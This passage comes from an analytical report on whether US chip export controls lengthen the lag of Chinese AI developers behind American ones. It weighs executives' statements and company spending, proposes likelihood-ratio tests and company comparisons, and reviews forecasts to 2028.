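But by complaining, Liang also told Washington that the controls were hurting one of China's best developers, and supporters of the controls have quoted him ever since. If he had only wanted the bans lifted, he would have done better to call them useless, as Huang does. Liang also volunteered that he had plenty of money, which would be an odd thing to say if he were seeking a subsidy.

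His change of tone between 2023 and 2024 also fits the timing of the rules, because Washington barred the A800 and H800 in between. But DeepSeek was also becoming more ambitious, and could have needed more chips than it had under any rules.

DeepSeek may have had more chips than it disclosed. CSIS points out that admitting to using H100s would mean confessing to illegal activity, so DeepSeek had a motive to understate its stock. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent had at least 10,000 of them. A company hiding chips would naturally talk about scarcity. On the other hand, DeepSeek's work on coping with a slow interconnect would have been largely wasted if it had had all the H100s it wanted.

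On balance, Liang's statement is good evidence that chips limited DeepSeek more than money did in the middle of 2024. It isn't evidence about Z.ai or MiniMax, which had no hedge fund behind them. It may not have stayed true even of DeepSeek, since CSIS reports that the company was said to be seeking venture capital by early 2025. Liang also didn't say how much better DeepSeek's models would have been with more chips.

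### Huang's "all the chips they need"

Huang said in a May 2026 television interview that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and therefore didn't need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If that were true, the controls would be costing Nvidia sales without holding China back, which is what Huang wants Washington to believe. Nvidia was also forecasting no revenue from China, and Huang may have attributed this to a lack of need to avoid criticising Beijing, whose approval the company wanted.

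The claim was general, he made it outside any legal proceeding, and it served his interests. It also conflicts with other statements by him and Nvidia. A year earlier he had told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion, which makes little sense if Chinese companies need no more chips. In its filing, Nvidia blamed Chinese restrictions for the unsold H200s, not a lack of demand. And in December he admitted to the smuggling, which there would be little reason for if China already had enough chips.

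Huang's views on China have shifted quickly before. In November 2025 he said that China was going to win the AI race, then issued a statement that the country was "nanoseconds behind", Tom's Hardware reported.

More charitably, Huang may have been talking about national security, since he went on to say that China had more than ample technology for its needs there. He could be right about that, because an army may well need far fewer chips than a frontier developer. But his remark deserves almost no weight as evidence that Chinese AI developers have enough compute.

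Huang's admission in December that chips are smuggled deserves much more weight, because he made it under oath and it helped senators who want tighter controls. But a flat denial would have been dangerous, because Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre the week before, according to Stanciuc. Huang also said the smuggling happened after computer makers had bought the chips, which protects Nvidia. He gave no quantity, so the admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't help anyone estimate its size. The next day, Liu (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *Absurd questions, political witch hunt* that Huang did not believe Nvidia chips were diverted to China.

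### What companies do

Chinese companies' spending is better evidence that they need chips than their complaints are. They have paid steep premiums for smuggled chips and signed large rental deals abroad, which they would have no reason to do just to win sympathy.

The timing of the smuggling is more informative than the price. Smuggling grew large only after the US banned sales of the A800 and H800 to China. AI chips were already scarce worldwide in 2023, so a general shortage can't easily explain the change. The controls probably caused this part of the shortage.

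Chinese developers have also turned away paying customers. For almost three weeks in February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for access to its models because it lacked server capacity. In January 2026 Z.ai cut daily sales of its programming subscription to a fifth of their previous level, and it raised prices the next month. Rationing is expensive, especially for a company losing as much money as Z.ai. But a sudden rise in demand can exceed any company's capacity, and these episodes show a shortage of computing capacity for serving users, not necessarily for training.

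Delayed models would be more direct evidence about training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. If its anonymous sources were right, Chinese chips were a poor substitute at the time, whatever Ren had told Xi. But developers postpone models for other reasons. Meta had one of the world's biggest collections of Nvidia chips and still held back the largest version of Llama 4 that year.

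The newest evidence is harder to interpret. Liu relays a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and foreign computing services to Chinese suppliers. Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia-related spending. The newspaper presents this as progress for Chinese technology. But the report came about two weeks after the remote-access rule and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments, so the companies may simply be buying what they can still get.

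Beijing's own conduct is evidence against a desperate chip shortage. It held up H200s in Hong Kong, which it would have been less likely to do if it thought Chinese developers couldn't manage without them. But it may have decided that building up Huawei was worth some delay to Chinese models, in which case the developers could still be very short of chips.

### American developers are short of chips too

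In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had run out of chips and would have to release GPT-4.5 in stages. In August, Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude use. Both companies had far more compute than DeepSeek, and no export rule stopped them from buying more.

A shortage means only that a company wants more than it can get at the current price. Suppose an American developer has 1,000 units of compute and wants 1,500, while a Chinese developer has 100 and wants 150. Each has two-thirds of what it wants, so their executives could make identical complaints even though the American developer has ten times as much compute. Readers could not infer that difference or its cause from the complaints.

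Comparisons are therefore more useful than complaints. Lin compared Alibaba's position with OpenAI's, and the premium on smuggled chips is the difference between prices inside and outside the legal market. The premium is better evidence about the controls, because American companies' greater wealth could have produced the difference Lin described even without export controls.

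## Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The length of the lag is a poor test because all five explanations can fit it. Better tests are how the lag changes in the two years after a large change in China's compute, and which Chinese developers fall further behind after losing a particular source of chips or training data.

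### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours explanation A over explanation B:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if A is true / probability if B is true

The new odds between two explanations are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each. Suppose the lag stays near seven months, its average from 2023 to 2025, for another year. To use invented numbers, the probability of this might be 60% under the follower explanation, 45% under the delay explanation, and in between under the other three. The largest ratio between any two explanations is then about 1.3. Someone who thought the follower and delay explanations equally likely would raise their probability for the follower explanation from 50% to only 57%, so another year at the same lag would do little to distinguish the two.

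Suppose that the compute ratio doubles and that two years later the lag is at least two months longer. The probability of this lag increase might be 70% under the compute explanation and 14% under the follower explanation. The increase would then be five times as likely under the compute explanation, so someone who started at 50% on it would move to 83%. If the lag hasn't grown by that much, the probabilities are 30% and 86%, a ratio of 0.35, and the compute explanation falls to 26%. The second result is weaker evidence, because the lag has often moved by more than two months for other reasons, and such movements could hide a real effect.

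Supporters and critics of the controls would choose different probabilities, but writing them down before the result comes in would at least make it harder to switch explanations afterwards. Several results can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the results are independent. The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index score many of the same models, so a wider gap on both should not be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

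### Eight observations

The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form. If the truth is a mixture, the results will fall in between.

| Observation | Compute | Capital and talent | Follower | Delay | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag after the controls double the compute ratio | About three months longer within two years | Little change if budgets hold up | Barely longer | Longer, but only once old chips are obsolete | Longer at first, then shorter again |
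| Lag after American companies block distillation | Somewhat longer | Slightly longer, as developers pay experts instead | Much longer | Somewhat longer | Little change |
| Chinese developers ranked by compute | The best-supplied have the best models | The richest have the best models | Little connection | A connection that strengthens each year | Little connection |
| Lag on fresh private tests, compared with public ones | Similar | Similar | Longer | Similar | Similar |
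| Lag on compute-heavy tasks, compared with others | Longer | Longer only where data is expensive | Longest on the newest abilities | Grows here first | Similar |
| A Chinese first in a new capability | Rare, and only where it takes little compute | Rare, and from a rich company | Almost never | Possible now, rarer later | Fairly common |
| Chinese progress while US developers withhold releases | Same pace | Same pace | Slows within months | Same pace for now | Same pace |
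| Response to an offer of H200s | Developers buy all they can | Developers can't afford many | Developers buy some, mainly to serve users | Developers buy them, and better models follow a year or more later | Developers buy few |

Partial results are available for some of these observations. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged further on CAISI's tests than on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, as the follower explanation predicts, though heavy training on benchmark-like tasks could also explain this. DeepSeek blamed a lack of training compute for V3.2's weaker knowledge of the world, which fits the compute explanation. A proper test would require deciding which tasks are compute-heavy before seeing the scores.

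### What would count against each explanation

The compute explanation would be hard to defend if the compute ratio doubled and stayed there for two years without changing the lag. It already fits poorly with how little Chinese developers' models differ. CFR judged DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 comparable on most public benchmarks, and found a much narrower gap among Chinese developers than between China and the United States. Chinese developers have very different amounts of compute, so their models should differ more if compute determined model quality.

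If a rich Chinese company fell behind because it couldn't get chips, that would count against the capital-and-talent explanation. Tencent may become an example. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the company expects a future Hunyuan model to take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced compute. "It sets everyone back in China," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November.

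Prices offer a quicker test. Restricted chips should get more expensive in China while they get cheaper elsewhere if the controls are binding, but not if Chinese developers mainly lack money. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that prices for controlled chips inside China have risen. The cost of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Rental prices move for many reasons, and they aren't directly comparable to black-market prices, but both moved as we'd expect if the controls were binding.

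If Chinese labs were repeatedly first to develop new capabilities, that would count against the follower explanation. So far there are only hints of this. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, but this was a slight improvement on a known task rather than a new capability.

A long period in which American companies withheld their models would be a stronger test. A short one occurred in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Washington ordered a halt to their use overseas, the South China Morning Post reported. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 about a month later, but that was far too soon to test anything, since Moonshot must have done much of the training before the suspension.

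Even a long suspension might not stop Chinese developers from following, because knowing that something is possible can be enough. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. The test would be cleaner if American companies didn't announce what their unreleased models could do.

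The delay explanation fails for a rule if the government enforces the rule for more than two years and the lag doesn't grow. The remote-access rule starts to affect existing data centres in February 2027, so its two years end in early 2029.

Finally, the adaptation explanation predicts that developers recover from a new shortage. Z.ai's latest releases look like an early test. The Business Times' sources said that the company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent private tests confirm that, scarcity may have led to a real gain in efficiency. Alibaba's next-generation model will be another test, because the company plans to train it on Chinese chips. If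 that model is as close to the American frontier as its predecessors were, Chinese developers need Nvidia less than the compute explanation implies.

### What the H20 and H200 episodes can show

A natural experiment is an event that changes one factor for reasons unconnected with the outcome. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and later offered to resume them, and in January 2026 it opened the way for H200 sales. Neither of these apparent natural experiments changed China's compute enough to have a visible effect on the lag.

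The H20 orders that Nvidia couldn't fill amounted to only about 2% of the compute ChinaTalk counted in April 2026. With frontier effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the lag formula converts that shortfall to a lag of less than four days. China had fewer chips in 2025, but even losing a tenth of its stock would have added only two weeks. The return of the H20 wasn't a useful experiment either, because Chinese regulators banned the imports.

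Any effect of the halt in H20 exports would be easier to find in services than in models, since the chip is best at serving users. Developers short of computing capacity often limit users' access first. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Scientific American). Comparing waiting times, prices and usage limits before and after April 2025 might reveal more than benchmark scores would.

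The H200 episode was potentially larger. In December 2025, IFP estimated that if the United States exported no chips and nobody smuggled any, it would have at least 21 times as much compute from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to less than seven times. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, and noted that Beijing had not restricted them. Beijing then restricted them, and the roughly 40,000 that Grunewald thinks got through add less than 2% to China's compute. If Beijing had also let in the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong, China would have had about a fifth more compute and, according to the formula, its lag would have been just under a month shorter.

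Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) describes Beijing holding back imports that Chinese technology companies wanted. This evidence of demand counts against versions of the capital-and-talent and adaptation explanations in which developers can't afford more chips or don't need them. But it doesn't show that they needed the chips for training. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted by Tao, thinks the H200's main strength is running finished models.

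### Three restrictions at almost the same time

The changes of autumn 2026 are large enough to matter, but they came close together. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, dates the American crackdown on smuggling to about a year earlier and more aggressive policing of distillation to September. On 17 November, Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments, and the remote-access rule took effect two days later. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November (Rhodium Group).

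If China's lag is five months longer in 2028, we couldn't tell from that alone how much each restriction contributed. The loss of chips might account for four months and the loss of distillation for one, or the other way round. The effects may also depend on each other, because a developer that can no longer copy American models' reasoning needs more compute to produce its own.

A simple comparison with the months before November would also be misleading. Caixin's *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), published two days before the remote-access rule took effect, described new models as already arriving more slowly amid compute constraints, so some of the slowdown came before the rule. The comparison would also miss growth that the rule prevented. According to Kok and colleagues, IFP had projected that the compute Chinese companies could use in foreign data centres would rise from about one million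 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule froze the total at one million, the comparison would show no loss, although Chinese companies would have 1.8 million fewer than projected.

The order of events may help separate the effects. American companies began policing distillation more strictly in September, but existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. Delays in the autumn are therefore more likely to come from the loss of distillation, or from older shortages, than from the loss of rented chips already in use. One of the Business Times' sources attributed GLM-5.5's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new compute rule could push the launch, which Z.ai had hoped for by year-end, into 2027. EconoTimes, summarising a Bloomberg broadcast, attributed the whole delay to the latest restrictions. Attributing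 it to the chip rule alone would leave out the part of the delay that came before the rule could have had an effect.

Differences between companies are more promising, because the restrictions don't hit every developer equally.

| Developer | Reliance on foreign rental | Reliance on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Very high: the vast majority of its Nvidia compute | High, according to Anthropic |
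| ByteDance | High | Low, according to ByteDance |
| Alibaba | Lower, thanks to its own data centres in China | High, according to Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | Probably lower, with some use of Huawei chips | Lower than Moonshot's, by Anthropic's count |

Suppose Moonshot's next big model arrives six months behind the company's usual schedule, ByteDance's four months behind and Alibaba's three. Moonshot and ByteDance both lost rented chips, but only Moonshot lost much distillation, so the two-month difference between them is the effect of losing distillation. The three-month difference between Moonshot and Alibaba is the effect of losing rented chips. That leaves one month of Moonshot's delay for causes that affected all three, such as the shortage Caixin described.

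Real data will be messier than this. Alibaba also rents some chips abroad, and ByteDance's account of its own training may be incomplete. One failed training run could cause a delay as long as any of these. The companies also affect one another. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects fierce competition for compute inside China, in which Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals (Kok and colleagues). A rule that barely affects DeepSeek and Alibaba directly could then still hurt them, or Alibaba could profit from it by charging the others more.

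This comparison would still be more useful than the national lag, which tracks only China's best model. If Moonshot fell six months behind schedule and Alibaba took its place at the top, the national lag might barely change even though the rule had done a lot of damage.

### What to expect by 2028

In Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario, the compute ratio doubles from six to 12. By the lag formula, that adds 2.3 to 3.3 months to the lag. If the compute explanation is right, and the ratio reaches 12 during 2027 and stays there, the lag on the ECI should average about nine months in the second half of 2028, up from about six in the summer of 2026.

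In Gan's model of a follower, by contrast, halving a Chinese developer's compute relative to its rival's would lengthen the lag by only about 11 days if research speed rises with the square root of compute. An average lag of more than eight months in late 2028 would favour the compute explanation, and one of less than seven would favour the follower explanation. The lag should be averaged over half a year because, as scaling01 notes, developers release models only every few weeks or months, so it jumps whenever a major one appears.

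This test depends on the ratio doubling, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy, somewhere between strict and permissive, is more likely. If the ratio rose only from six to eight, the formula would add about a month to the lag, which would be indistinguishable from the usual fluctuations. The test also assumes that distillation continues as before, which it may not.

By coincidence, nine months is also the most widely reported forecast, but it rests on different reasoning. The figure in Ahmed's article appears to come from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. According to Parekh's summary of that report, DeepSeek researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the gap could widen to nine months, from three to six, if American companies shut off distillation completely. Those discussions came before the remote-access rule, so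 the forecast doesn't include the rule's effect.

The estimate deserves some weight because the researchers know how DeepSeek trains its models and weren't trying to persuade the public. It puts the benefit of distillation at three to six months, towards the top of the range suggested by other evidence, which is a few weeks to five months. But the estimate reached the public third-hand, and no calculation has been published to support it.

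The forecast of a wider gap through 2027 is vaguer. Tao attributes it to a CNBC report of 29 November, which cited both tighter access to Nvidia chips and the limits on distillation as causes. Tao doesn't say how large the gap would be or how much each cause would contribute, so almost any increase would fit the forecast.

| Forecast | Condition | Predicted result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek researchers, via The Information | Distillation stops completely | Lag of nine months, up from three to six | None |
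| CNBC, via Tao | Less access to chips and to distillation | The gap could widen | Through 2027 |
| Moonshot, via The Business Times | Foreign compute cut off entirely | 12 months or more between big releases, instead of six | None |
| Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, via EconoTimes | American companies adopt more powerful chips | The gap could widen | The next two years |
| Lag formula with Rhodium's strict scenario | Compute ratio doubles to 12 | Lag of about nine months | Second half of 2028 |
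| Anthropic | Washington closes the loopholes | Lead of 12 to 24 months | 2028 |

Moonshot's forecast can be converted into months of lag. After a record-setting Chinese release, the lag grows by a month every month until another Chinese model does better. If releases come every six months, the lag averages three months more than on release day, and if they come every 12 months, it averages six months more. Slowing from a release every six months to one every 12 would by itself add three months to the average lag, provided that each new model was equally far behind at release and no other Chinese developer released a better model in between.

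If the loss of chips added three months and the loss of distillation another three to six, the lag would grow from about six months to between 12 and 15. That would be within Anthropic's range for 2028, but the controls would have caused only part of the increase. A lag of nine months would be harder to interpret, because either loss alone could have added the three months.

Forecasts like these have been wrong before. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model close to the American frontier was still at least six months away (Fortune (2026)). The size of their error depends on the test, since Kimi K3 was more than four months behind on the ECI. But people who expected American advantages to hold the country back underestimated China, and the forecasts of late 2026 rely on much the same reasoning.

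### Data that nobody has published

Chinese developers have some of the most useful missing facts. DeepSeek named the chips it used to train V3, but CFR points out that it didn't name any in its report on V4. American officials have asserted that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips. A developer that used smuggled chips is unlikely to admit it, but Alibaba and Tencent could publish the chip type and training hours for any model they trained legally.

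Nvidia could settle what happened to the H200 by publishing its shipments by chip and destination. If its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that quarter had covered all 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, the price would have been $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Most of that stockpile therefore can't have been part of those sales, unless the reported number of chips is wrong.

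Estimates of the chips inside China also disagree. A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimates that Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each provide about a third of the country's domestic compute. Excluding foreign rental, ChinaTalk's figures put the Chinese-made share at half and the smuggled share at a quarter. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it may only have become harder to detect. Customs agencies could help by giving AI servers their own category, since Nanos and colleagues could only infer from average prices that shipments contained them.

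Under the remote-access rule, data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies now have to apply for licences. The Commerce Department should therefore soon know much better than any outsider how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. It could fill a large gap in the evidence by publishing quarterly totals without naming customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI could show whether the crackdown on distillation is working by reporting how many suspicious exchanges they block each month. Measuring what distillation adds to a model takes an experiment. Researchers at the University of Virginia suggested distilling different models into newly pre-trained ones and checking whether the new models gain general abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have the chips to try this at a realistic size and can use their own models as teachers.

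CAISI is best placed to improve the measurement of the lag itself. It has unpublished tests, but it chooses which Chinese models to evaluate and when. Testing the leading model from each big Chinese developer, including ByteDance, every quarter would produce the company-by-company record needed for the comparison of Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba. The record would have to start before mid-February 2027 to provide a baseline.
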